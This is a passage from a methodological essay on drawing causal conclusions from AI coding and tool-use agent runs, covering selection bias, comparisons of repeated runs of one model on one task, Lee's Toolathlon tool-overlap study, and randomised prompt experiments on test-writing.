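Leaving out the runs that reach the limit doesn't solve the problem, because whether a run reaches it is a post-treatment variable. *SWE-smith* reports that SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded in 60% of the runs that it ended itself, nearly matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63%. But this figure excludes more than half of the smaller model's failures. If nearly all its successes came in runs that it ended itself, its overall success rate must have been below about 43%. The 60% helps show whether the model stops at the right time. A comparison of the models' success rates should include every run and count those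 that reach the limit without a working patch as failures.

Crashes cause similar problems. Zhao and colleagues paired 240 tasks with 21 combinations of model and scaffold, for a possible 5,040 runs. Of these, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. They then kept only the 89 tasks for which they had a run from every combination, and lost another 75 runs to failed executions. The final 1,794 runs are 36% of the possible total. They attribute the abnormal endings mainly to infrastructure, and random server faults would introduce little bias. But the excluded runs also include timeouts, which are more likely when an agent is slow or stuck. The longest failures may therefore be missing, and if so, the median of 27 steps is too low. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may introduce bias, and note that the remaining runs are fairly balanced between easy, medium and hard tasks.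 However, the remaining runs on hard tasks may still differ from the excluded ones.

Robins and colleagues also use weights to account for dropout. If half of a group of runs that looked alike at step 30 later crashed, each surviving run counts twice. This requires researchers to keep the partial records of crashed runs, and it works only if those records include whatever made a crash more likely.

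Researchers can also select runs by the behaviour they are studying. Chen and colleagues' figures for how often agents ran their tests cover only the roughly 72% of runs with a test file. Counting the other runs as zeros shrinks the gap between unresolved and resolved runs by about a fifth.

The timing of tests has no such remedy, because a run in which the agent wrote no tests has no timing to compare. Leaving out these runs may distort the comparison even within a single model. Gemini 3 Pro resolved 135 tasks without writing a test file. If it tends to write tests on tasks that are harder for it, the successes left in the analysis will be the harder ones, which will resemble its failures more closely than its typical successes do.

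## Comparing runs of the same model on the same task

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. A *mixed-outcome unit* is one model paired with one task, where the repeated runs include both successes and failures. Comparing the successes with the failures within such a unit removes two confounders, the model's ability and the task's difficulty, because both are the same in every run. Comparing different agents on one task, as Mehtiyev and Assunção did with run length, controls only for difficulty.

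Mixed outcomes are common. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), where agents carry out emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit, 268 of 876 pairs of model and task (30.6%) had both successes and failures across three runs. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, reports 28.0% for the first three valid attempts. In the tool-use benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026), rerunning the same model with the same basic scaffold changed the outcome in 21.4% of pairs of runs. Switching scaffolds changed it only slightly more often (24.7%), so a success under one scaffold and a failure under another may differ only by luck.

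Failed runs often lack steps that the model can perform. For 10 of the 12 models in *AeroCopilotBench*, more than half of the required steps missing from a failed run appeared in at least one of the model's other two runs on that task.

### Lee's study of tool use

Lee (2026) uses mixed-outcome units in *Capable but Unreliable* to argue that agents fail because they stray from the usual way of doing a task. The runs come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Tool Decathlon*. In one task, the agent collects homework from an email inbox, runs each student's Python file and enters the marks in the course software Canvas. A script written for the task then checks the result.

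The public archive contains 7,003 runs, in which 22 models attempted the tasks, normally three times each. The most successful was Claude 4.5 Opus, at 43.5%, and stronger models have come out since. Lee sorted the 2,286 units that had exactly three runs:

| Result of the three runs | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
| One or two succeeded | 515 | 22.5% |
| None succeeded | 1,485 | 65.0% |

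For each task, the *canonical* tool set C contains the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. If T is the set of tools that a particular run used, its overlap score is

A = (number of tools in both T and C) / (number of tools in T or C or both).

For example, one task asks the agent to collect data about GitHub projects and save it. The canonical set has three tools, which fetch structured data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that used these three and a tool for fetching web pages would score 3/4. A run that used only the two fetching tools would score 1/4. The score ignores the order, number and content of the calls.

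For each unit, Lee subtracted the failed runs' average score from the successful runs' average score. In the 488 units where other models had enough successful runs to define a canonical set, the mean gap was 0.060 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Successful runs had the higher average score in 59.8% of units. In a regression within units, the gap corresponds to a 5.3-percentage-point difference in the chance of success.

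An obvious worry is circularity. If a successful run helps to define the canonical set, it will tend to resemble that set. The main result therefore leaves out all runs by the same family of models when defining the set. Lee also tried several other versions:

| Version of the analysis | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| Set defined from all successful runs | 0.082 |
| Leaving out the model being scored | 0.067 |
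| Leaving out its whole family (main result) | 0.060 |
| Ignoring tools named after the task's application | 0.036 |
| Adjusting for the length of the run | 0.053 |
| Leaving out the most influential task | 0.050 |

Changing the threshold for the canonical set from 50% to 40%, 60% or 70% of successful runs barely changed the gap. The gap was positive for all 11 model families, although close to zero for DeepSeek.

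The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if units were independent, and units that share a task have similar canonical sets. Even so, successful runs in this archive do use the usual tools more. The gap was positive for 56 of 70 tasks, and if each task were equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a million.

### What the random draws establish

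Lee goes further and concludes that straying from the canonical set causes failures. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Runs in the same unit have the same model and the same task.
2. Only the randomness of sampling makes them differ.
3. That randomness is unrelated to which runs would succeed.
4. Successful runs stay closer to the canonical set than failed ones.
5. Straying from the set therefore causes some of the failures.

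The first premise is true by design, and the second is nearly true. Toolathlon includes some remote services and live information, such as train timetables, that could change between runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that runs would also not be independent if one altered a database that another used later. These differences are probably not the main source of mixed outcomes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) resets its business software to the same state before every run, yet one model's scores on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

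The third premise is wrong. The software that draws the model's next words has no information about the task, so the random numbers it uses are independent of the model and the task. But besides the choice of tools, those numbers affect how the agent interprets the instructions, which file it opens and what it writes there. Any of these can influence both which tools it uses later and whether it succeeds.

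Suppose that one model attempts one task 1,000 times and, purely by chance, misreads the instructions in half of the runs. It succeeds in 80% of runs when it understands them and 20% when it misreads them, whichever tools it uses. Misreading also leads it to unusual tools:

| Instructions | Used the usual tools | Runs | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | yes | 450 | 360 |
| Understood | no | 50 | 40 |
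| Misread | yes | 150 | 30 |
| Misread | no | 350 | 70 |

Runs with the usual tools succeed 65% of the time (390 of 600), and the other runs succeed 27.5% of the time (110 of 400). The model and task are fixed, and the runs differ only because of random draws, yet the choice of tools has no effect on success. The gap in success rates would measure the effect of the tools only if the random draws affected success solely through the choice of tools.

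Random variation between runs can matter even when it doesn't change which tools the agent uses. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task, with the temperature at zero. The first 93 tokens (words and fragments of words that the model generates) were identical. Then one run continued with a phrase about searching for a class, and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and resolved the task. Both searches used the same shell tool, so a score based on tool names would be the same for both.

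Sampling makes the first tool call close to a random assignment. All runs in a unit begin with the same instructions, so a difference in that call must come from chance or from a difference in the system that serves the model. Lee examined 308 runs that began with a minority choice of tool within their unit. They succeeded 51.3% of the time (95% interval 45.6% to 57.0%), compared with 49.4% for all runs in mixed-outcome units. Lee presents this as evidence that the randomness is unrelated to success. It is also the closest the study comes to a randomised experiment on tool choice, and it shows no clear effect. However, a model may write some reasoning before its first call, and that reasoning can also affect later steps, so the comparison tests the whole first reply rather than the tool choice alone.

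### A gap that appears late

Lee also measured the gap at five points in each run:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in overlap score |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The first three values are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee infers that these failures come from gradual drift and not from a single mistake near the start. But an early mistake need not change which tools an agent uses. An agent might copy the wrong column from a spreadsheet, continue with the usual tools, and try unusual ones only when an error message appears. Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in command-line agents, whose decisive errors typically came well before the first visible sign of trouble. We would expect a late gap if trouble made agents leave the usual path.

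The final increase could also come from the failure itself. In the GitHub task, the model GLM-4.6 succeeded in one run after six steps. In a failed run, it chose the same tools for the first five steps, then fetched a web page at step 6. It made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and ended without writing the file. The task requires writing the file, and the file-writing tool belongs to the canonical set, so not writing the file both made the run fail and lowered its score. Leaving out GLM's family when defining the set doesn't solve this, because other models also have to write the file to succeed.

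Very short runs, such as those where the agent gave up or broke down almost immediately, may also account for part of the main result. The analysis by stage leaves out runs with fewer than four tool calls and some others for which a set could not be defined, and its gap at the end is 0.039 instead of 0.060.

Lee gives further evidence for drift. After a call outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. The increase was larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7). The calculation adjusts for how often each run makes such calls overall, but not for problems that begin partway through. If a login fails, an agent may make several unusual calls in a row because it still can't log in, not because one led to the next.

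Lee acknowledges that the study cannot exclude an unobserved difference between runs that affects both tool use and success. To address this, Lee proposes an experiment that would copy runs at the 75% point, let one copy continue and steer the other towards canonical tools. Until someone runs it, the 0.060 gap is good evidence that runs of equal ability and difficulty differ consistently, but weak evidence that changing the tools would change the results.

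### The projected benefit of restarting

The paper's most practical claim is that a monitor could raise success rates by 8.8 points among the runs it restarts. The monitor would flag the third of runs with the lowest overlap scores at 75% completion. These runs succeeded 44.9% of the time, and Lee projects 53.7% after a restart. The projection comes from the regression, and no runs were actually restarted. It assumes that the link between tool use and success is causal, and that a restarted run would use the canonical tools as much as the successful runs did.

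The second assumption is generous, because a restart is another attempt by the same model and may fail like any other. Since runs in mixed-outcome units succeeded 49.4% of the time overall, fresh attempts in a typical unit might succeed four or five percentage points more often than the flagged runs, even if tools had no effect.

A restart also gives up the current run, which might have succeeded. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that restarting helps if a new run is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current run is if it continues. They did restart real runs, but they decided when to restart by measuring these two probabilities instead of looking at tool choices. At 75% completion, the remaining budget may be too small for a new run, so Lee's monitor would often need extra steps. A fairer comparison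 would then be to give the same number of extra attempts to runs chosen at random.

Using the monitor would also require knowing when a run was 75% complete, although a run's length is unknown until it ends, and having successful runs by other models on the same task. The monitor could not identify which units were mixed, so it would use some restarts on tasks that the model always fails and interrupt some runs on tasks that the model always solves.

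### What would make two runs comparable

A fair comparison needs runs that were alike, up to the moment of a choice, in everything that shaped the choice. Let H be the agent's context at that moment, meaning its instructions and everything in the conversation so far. The agent might now reread a file (action 1) or edit it (action 0), and Y(1) and Y(0) are the results that would follow. The requirement is

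P(action 1 | H, Y(1), Y(0)) = P(action 1 | H).

Once we know the context, knowing how the run would turn out does not help us predict which action the agent will choose.

Agent runs can come close to meeting this requirement, since the recorded context contains nearly everything that could have influenced the agent's choice. For example, a second bug in a file the agent has never opened may affect whether it succeeds but can't affect its choice, so the bug is not a confounder once the context is fixed.

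Long contexts almost never repeat across runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times on each SWE-bench Verified task, for 60,000 runs. Repeated runs diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

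Recording only the type of each action produces more matches between runs. Mehta gave agents three tools for answering questions from a small collection of documents, and ran four models ten times each on each of 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. But these runs took only about five steps. Runs tend to diverge early even in simple pipelines of this kind, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps. Two runs that use the same sequence of tools can also send different queries and read different documents.

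*Approximate matching* pairs runs that are similar in the features most likely to matter. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether rereading the code helps after a failed test. For each run in which the agent reread the code, the researcher could look for another run of the same model on the same task in which the agent edited immediately. In both runs, a test should have just failed, the agent should have already found the faulty file, and about the same number of steps should remain. If no run is close enough, the researcher leaves that case out. This is much fairer than comparing all successes with all failures, but it works only if the chosen features capture what influenced both the decision to reread and the outcome. With three runs per model and task, there will also be few such pairs.

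*Weighting* keeps more of the runs. As in the zidovudine study, each case counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the action taken. This probability is called the *propensity*. Medical researchers have to estimate it from patients' records, but researchers studying an agent could often measure it directly by giving the model the saved context 100 times and counting how often it chooses to reread, without carrying out any of the actions. They would need the same model and settings as in the original run, and its complete context.

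Measured propensities would also solve much of the problem of contexts that never repeat. Among moments where the agent has the same probability of rereading, chance decides whether it does, even if the contexts have little else in common. Suppose there are 200 moments after failed tests where the agent rereads with probability 80%, and 200 where it does so with probability 20%. In the first group, runs succeed 30% of the time after rereading and 20% after editing. In the second, the rates are 70% and 60%. Overall, rereading looks harmful, with 38% success compared with 52% for editing, because the agent mostly rereads when the run is already less likely to succeed. Comparing moments with the same propensity gives the correct effect, which is that rereading raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

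Both methods need *overlap*, meaning that the agent sometimes takes each action in each kind of situation. Researchers can leave out moments where the agent almost always does the same thing, but their result then applies only to moments where it could plausibly have acted differently. In 23.1% of Lee's mixed-outcome units, the three runs had nearly identical overlap scores, so those units provide little information about straying from the usual tools.

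A run's overlap score depends on every tool call in the run, so estimating the effect of following the canonical set throughout would require adjusting at every step, with methods like those Robins developed.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

When researchers can't rule out hidden differences, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how large such a difference would have to be to explain the result. The Cornfield inequalities are one version, and another suits comparisons within matched groups.

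If tool use had no connection with success, the successful runs should have the higher overlap score in about half of the units. Lee found that they did in 59.8% of 488 units. A hidden difference between the runs, such as a misreading in some of them, could produce this imbalance even if tools had no effect. If that difference raised the share from 50% to about 55% (odds of 1.2 to 1), the observed 59.8% would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. If it raised the share to 59.8% (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would explain the whole imbalance.

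This calculation is rough because it treats units as independent, counts ties against the finding and ignores the size of each gap. But it suggests that a modest hidden difference would be enough to explain the finding. In the invented example of misread instructions, if only one run in a pair of one success and one failure used the usual tools, the odds that it was the successful run are 4.9 to 1. That is far higher than needed to explain the real data. Sensitivity analysis can't establish whether such a difference exists. A researcher would have to read the runs for early misunderstandings or tool errors and check whether they are more common in the failures.

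### Which runs the result describes

Even if the 0.060 gap were entirely causal, it would describe only the mixed-outcome units, which are 22.5% of the total. Tasks that a model always solved or never solved don't contribute to the gap because all their runs had the same outcome, and canonical tools might matter more or less for those tasks. Lee shows that average overlap rises steadily from units that always failed (0.525) to units that always succeeded (0.665), but this comparison again mixes different models and tasks.

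Which units count as mixed also depends on the number of runs. If a model has probability p of solving a task, the probability of a mixed result in three independent runs is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

If a model solves a task 50% of the time, three runs have a 75% chance of including both a success and a failure. If it solves the task 90% of the time, the chance is only 27%, rising to 57% with eight runs. A three-run study that compares successes with failures therefore draws disproportionately on tasks that the model solves about half the time. Three runs are also too few to identify the tasks that are beyond a model. Lee treats three failures as a gap in capability, but a model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all three attempts about half the time.

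More runs per task don't always produce a large group of tasks with both successes and failures to compare. Shen and colleagues ran one model eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model always solved 77 tasks and never solved 28, which left 45 with mixed results. It succeeded between two and six times on only 21 of those 45.

The models are not equally represented either. Among the Toolathlon tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus solved at least once, 46.8% had mixed results, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *ScienceIDE*, a Gemini model had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks and OpenAI's Astra on eight. As models become more reliable, fewer of their tasks will have both successful and failed runs to compare. Comparing such runs also misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took at most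 two different sequences of actions in ten runs.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a much larger archive of coding runs, also lets researchers compare successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. It contains attempts by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one scaffold, OpenHands. The model attempted each task four or eight times, depending on the collection the task came from. One analysis that makes this comparison reports 413,278 runs. Together AI lists 258,134 runs, of which 155,144 succeeded. These two numbers add up to 413,278, so the analysis appears to count every success twice. It leaves the duplicates out of its comparisons, so the error affects only the reported size.

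Using the same archive, Together AI reports that failed runs took 18–28% more steps than successful ones, but the comparison pools all tasks within each collection, so differences in task difficulty could explain the gap.

When researchers test dozens of behaviours, some will differ by chance. Badertdinov and Golubev randomly split repeated runs of the same agent into two halves and compared the halves on six measures of behaviour. At least one measure differed "significantly" in 30.5% of the splits, but three or more did so in only 0.8%.

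How researchers select pairs matters too. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the archive to train models that judge whether a run succeeded. It first removes the roughly 16% of runs that exceed 64,000 tokens or contain no patch, then takes one success and one failure from each of many issues. This filter may be sensible for training, but failed runs in the archive tend to be longer, so anyone who used the pairs to study behaviour would miss many of the runs in which the agent got stuck.

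## Experiments that change the instructions

In the comparisons so far, the agent chose whether to write a test or reread a file, and researchers had to work out what led to that choice. They can partly control the choice by changing the agent's instructions. In a randomised prompt experiment, researchers randomly assign each run an instruction that either encourages or discourages a behaviour, so neither the difficulty of the task nor trouble during the run can influence which instruction the run gets.

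Suppose a researcher has two versions of a scaffold's instructions. In version A, the researcher asks the agent to write at least one new test file, and in version B, not to write any. Before each run, the software picks one version at random and records which it picked. The researcher then compares the success rates of all runs assigned A and all runs assigned B, including those in which the agent ignored the request. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* comparison.

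An agent normally starts each run afresh, so researchers can have it attempt every task under both versions of the instructions. The two groups of runs then contain exactly the same tasks, whereas doctors usually can't put the same patients in both groups. Researchers should still randomise the order of the runs, because a provider may update its model or servers during the experiment.

### From the instruction to the behaviour

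This comparison gives the effect of the instruction, which is not the same as the effect of testing. Suppose agents write tests in 90% of the runs with version A and 40% of the runs with version B, and that these runs succeed 65% and 60% of the time. The instruction is worth 5 percentage points. But it changed the agent's behaviour in only about half of the runs, so if the whole improvement came from those runs, testing added 10 points to their success rate:

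effect of the behaviour = (difference in success rate) / (difference in the share of runs with the behaviour) = 5 / 0.5 = 10 points.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) call this quantity the *local average treatment effect*. It is local because it applies only to the units whose behaviour the assignment changes, here the runs that would include a test under version A but not under version B. The experiment does not measure the effect of a test in runs that would include one under either version. The calculation also assumes that no run would include a test under version B but not under version A.

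The most important condition is the *exclusion restriction*, which requires the instruction to affect success only through the behaviour in question. Let Y(b, z) be the result of a run with behaviour b and instruction z. Then Y(1, A) must equal Y(1, B), and Y(0, A) must equal Y(0, B). For example, if the agent writes a test, the result must be the same whether or not the instruction asked for one.

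An instruction may well affect a language model's success in ways other than through the behavior it requests, because the model has the instruction in its context at every step. A request for tests might also make it read the issue more carefully or run the project's existing tests more often. Zhang gives an example with skills, which are stored instructions that some agents can look up. Suppose that a list of skill descriptions in the prompt helps the agent on every task, but the full text of each skill is useless. Giving the agent the skills then raises its success rate, but a researcher who divides that gain by how often the agent opens a skill will wrongly attribute the list's effect to the full text.

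Randomly assigning instructions does not ensure that they affect success only through the behaviour being studied (the exclusion restriction). A developer who only wants to know which instructions to use does not need this assumption, because they can compare success rates between runs assigned different instructions, whether or not the agents followed them (the intention-to-treat comparison).

### Asking four models for more tests or fewer

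After comparing resolved and unresolved runs, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the agents' instructions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could have tested more often, so the researchers added a request for at least one runnable test file, separate from the project's own tests. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner already tested almost every time, so for them the researchers removed the suggestion to test from mini-SWE-agent's default instructions and added an instruction not to write any new test files or scripts.

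Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under the changed instructions, which gave 2,000 pairs of runs. In this table, a gain is a task that the model resolved only with the changed instructions, and a loss is one that it resolved only in the baseline run:

| Model | Request | Runs with a test file | Gains | Losses | Change in tasks resolved | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
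| GPT-5.2 | more tests | 0.6% → 64.8% | 27 | 27 | 0 | −2.9 to +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | more tests | 61.6% → 97.4% | 17 | 22 | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no tests | 97.4% → 29.6% | 43 | 56 | −13 | −6.5 to +1.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no tests | 89.2% → 14.8% | 48 | 57 | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the gains and losses. The shares of runs with a test file come from adding up counts in an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different method to detect them.

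The instructions changed behaviour greatly, but not in every run. GPT-5.2 did not follow the request in about a third of its runs, and Kimi wrote test files in 148 runs despite the ban. The results changed much less. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed to check whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain. None of the four differences was statistically significant, with p-values ranging from 0.23 for Kimi to 1.0 for GPT-5.2.

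The changes in resource use were much larger for the models that had to stop testing:

| Model | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (more tests) | +5.5% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (more tests) | −2.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (no tests) | −35.4% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner (no tests) | −24.5% | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Kimi's input fell by more than its number of calls because each call includes the whole conversation so far, which makes the last calls of a long run the largest. Halving the input may be worth resolving 13 fewer tasks, but the interval extends to a loss of about 32.

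Chen and colleagues reused public runs as their baseline rather than running a randomised trial. The two sets of runs used different software releases, and each task had only one run per condition. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of anything else that changed between the two sets.

The same models might have scored slightly lower on a second run even with unchanged instructions, because the researchers had chosen the highest-ranked model from each family, and a high rank is usually partly luck. The results hint weakly at such an effect. None of the four models improved, although two were asked to write more tests and two were told to write none. Altogether there were 135 gains and 162 losses, but chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about one time in eight, so it may mean nothing.

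### A 23-point gap and a 2-point estimate

The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner. In its ordinary runs, the model resolved 62.7% of tasks when it wrote a test file and 39.7% when it didn't, a gap of 23 points. A ban on writing tests reduced the share of runs with tests by 74.4 points. If writing tests caused the whole gap, the ban should have lowered the success rate by about 17 points, or 86 tasks, but the model resolved only 9 fewer tasks.

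Dividing the change in success by the change in test writing gives

−1.8 / −0.744 = +2.4 points

for the effect of writing tests. The interval runs from about −3 to +8 points if we treat the change in test writing as known exactly. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Only the instructions changed.** The different software releases already make this doubtful.
- **The ban affected success only by removing test files.** It also covered other scripts, such as those an agent writes to reproduce a bug. If losing those scripts did some of the damage, the estimate gives test files too much credit.
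- **A test file is the right thing to count.** The model may have moved its checks into commands that leave no file behind. A run that went from five test files to one also counts as unchanged.
- **The ban never caused a run to include a test.** Four tasks had a test file only in the run with the ban, but this could easily be chance.

Even if all of this holds, the estimate applies only to runs in which the ban stopped the model from writing tests. It does not cover tasks on which the model would write a test despite the ban.

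These assumptions would have to be badly wrong for writing tests to have a 23-point effect. The other changes would have had to raise the success rate by about 15 points, almost exactly cancelling the harm from losing the test files. That seems unlikely, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that writing tests does not cause most of the gap, though it is poor evidence about whether the true effect is zero, three points or slightly negative.

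The same calculation gives 0 points for GPT-5.2 (−4.5 to +4.5), −2.8 for Gemini (−9.6 to +4.0) and +3.8 for Kimi (−1.9 to +9.6). Gemini has the widest interval although its results changed least between the two conditions. It already wrote tests in most runs, so the request changed its behaviour in only about 36% of runs, and dividing by that share nearly triples the width of the interval.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

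The February 2026 version of the paper states that changes in the volume of tests "do not significantly change final outcomes". It also states an aim to "quantify the causal effects" of the tests. In the revised version, the question is instead how "observed task outcomes" change when the prompt changes. The newer wording is better supported, because the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the tests and was too small to detect modest effects of the instructions.

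GPT-5.2's score didn't change, but the interval of −2.9 to +2.9 points includes the 2.6 points that separated it from Claude Opus 4.5, the highest-ranked of the six models. An instruction that raised GPT-5.2 to first place would more likely than not have missed statistical significance in this experiment.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when an effect of a given size is real. For paired runs, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the usual 5% level is roughly

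n = 7.85 × f / d²,

where f is the share of pairs in which the two results differ and d is the difference in success rate that the researcher wants to detect. For GPT-5.2, the results differed in 54 of 500 pairs, so f is 0.108. Detecting a 2-point change would take 7.85 × 0.108 / 0.02², or about 2,100 pairs. With 500 pairs, the power is only about 27%. DeepSeek's results differed in 105 pairs, so it would need about 4,100.

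SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the extra pairs would have to come from repeated runs. Five runs of each task under each instruction would be enough for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues spent about $1,600 on the models, or roughly 80 cents for each of the 2,000 new runs. At that rate, such an experiment would cost about $4,000 per model. To draw conclusions about other tasks, researchers would also have to account for the small number of different tasks, for example by resampling whole tasks as the GraceBench researchers did.

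Interpreting the gains and losses also requires repeated baseline runs. Some, and possibly all, of GPT-5.2's 54 changes would have occurred by chance without any new instruction. In *MultiVerse*, running the same model again changed about twice as large a share of outcomes.

So the 27 losses aren't 27 tasks on which asking for tests does harm. Zhang shows that repeating runs a few times does not remove this problem. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task, with or without some new component, and attempts each task three times with it and three times without. By chance alone, it will do worse with the component on about 34% of the tasks. Adding more tasks would only bring the measured share closer to 34%, even though the component harms none of them.

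GPT-5.2's equal numbers of gains and losses may mean that the request made no difference to any task. They could also mean that the request helped on some tasks and harmed about as many others, in which case developers would benefit from knowing when to use it. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by running the baseline twice and comparing the results. If about 11% of results changed between those runs too, chance alone could explain the 54 changes.

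### Sorting runs by whether the agent complied

Restricting the intention-to-treat comparison to runs in which the agent followed the instruction loses the benefit of randomisation, because compliance happens after assignment and depends on the run.

When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 resolved 238 of the 324 tasks on which it wrote a test file (73.5%) and 121 of the 176 on which it didn't (68.8%). In the baseline runs, where it wrote almost no test files, it had also resolved 238 of the first group and 121 of the second. Because the 4.7-point gap existed without the request, it must be due to chance or to the agent following the request on tasks it was already more likely to solve, and it isn't evidence that writing tests helps.

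DeepSeek's results show the same problem. On the 376 tasks where the baseline run had a test file and the run under the ban did not, the model had 29 gains and 49 losses. This difference would be statistically significant on its own, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to removing tests in their February version. However, the model also had 10 gains and 3 losses on the 50 tasks where neither run had a test file, and removing tests can't explain those changes.

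Selection could explain part of both results. DeepSeek's baseline runs without a test file had a low success rate, perhaps because something went wrong early in some of them. New attempts at the same tasks start without that problem, so they will tend to do better whatever the instructions. Similarly, baseline runs with a test file are a somewhat luckier group, so new attempts at those tasks will tend to do worse.

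In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) studied this problem in agents that can look up skills. They gave 17 models short programming and mathematics problems to attempt twice, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. The library for programming problems held nine skills, and each search added the full text of the three best matches to the model's context.

They then calculated two figures. The *retrieval lift* uses only the runs with the search tool, and compares success on tasks where the model retrieved a skill with success on tasks where it didn't. The *paired contrast* takes just the tasks where the model retrieved a skill, and compares its success on them with and without the tool. For two of the models, the results on three samples of 80 programming problems were:

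| Model and sample | Retrieval lift (points) | Paired contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first | +6.2 | −15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, second | +16.2 | −15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, third | +4.4 | −22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, first | +31.6 | −9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, second | −11.5 | −15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, third | +46.2 | −23.1 |

In five of these six cases, retrieving skills looks useful in the first comparison and harmful in the second. On another set of programming problems, three Qwen models had a negative lift and a positive paired contrast. Even in runs without the tool, models often had quite different success rates on the tasks where they would retrieve a skill and those where they wouldn't. The lift therefore partly compares easier tasks with harder ones, which helps explain why the two measures disagree.

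The paired contrast removes that difference but still selects tasks by what the agent did in one of the two runs. Zhang shows why this matters with an extreme example in which all tasks are identical, every run has a 50% chance of success, and the search tool has no effect. If the agent happens to search in exactly the runs that are going to succeed, runs with a search succeed 100% of the time, while separate runs of the same tasks without the tool succeed 50% of the time. The paired contrast is then +50 points, even though the tool has no effect. If the agent searched only in runs that were going to fail, the contrast would be −50 points.

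The result also depends on how the two runs are linked. If the same coin flip decided the outcome of both runs in a pair, the bias in Zhang's example would disappear. Cho and Park used the same random seed for both runs, but only one prompt described the search tool, so nobody knows how closely the luck in the two runs matched.

Cho and Park acknowledge that the agent's own run selects the tasks, so their figure is not an unbiased causal effect. They also tried replacing the skills with irrelevant ones or uninformative filler. DeepSeek's paired contrast was −15.9 points with the real skills, −15.1 with irrelevant ones and −10.2 with filler. The corresponding figures for Gemini were −17.9, −15.4 and −5.0. Even filler is associated with worse results, so bad advice in the skills can't be the whole explanation. The extra text may distract the models, or they may search more often in runs that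 have already started badly.

Comparing all tasks with and without the search tool avoids this difficulty, because the agent's behaviour does not affect which runs are included. The comparison estimates the effect of making the tool available, including on tasks where the agent never uses it. This is less specific than the effect of reading a skill.

### Neutral instructions, fresh baselines and shams

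A better version of the testing experiment would add another control group. The request for tests gave the agent more to do, but it also made the instructions longer. A third group could receive an extra sentence of the same length and tone about something that shouldn't affect the repair, such as how to format the final message. If that group also resolved five fewer tasks, the request for tests would not be the obvious cause. A group with the original instructions would still be useful because any added sentence might affect the results.

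The baseline runs should be new and take place during the same period as the others. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field trial that did this with sales agents on 100 websites. Between May and September 2026, software randomly assigned each visitor to one of the agents or to none, and all the agents ran at the same time in the same scaffold. Before any agent went live, the researchers also ran an *A/A test*, which compares groups that receive identical treatment and should find no difference. It passed on 98 of the 100 sites. For a coding benchmark, two sets of runs with identical instructions would serve the same purpose and also show how often results change by chance.

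A fair comparison also needs a decision about budgets. A developer deciding whether to ask for tests has to accept their cost along with any benefit. Zhang points out that comparing agents under a common spending limit answers the different question of which agent to choose when money is limited. Researchers have to set the limit in advance, because actual spending is a post-treatment variable. In a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that Zhang discusses, the benefits of adding new components to a web agent often vanished when the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. Kimi used about half as much input per task when tests were banned, so a developer could afford almost two attempts for the same input cost. Kimi might then do better without tests, if the developer had a good way to choose between the attempts.

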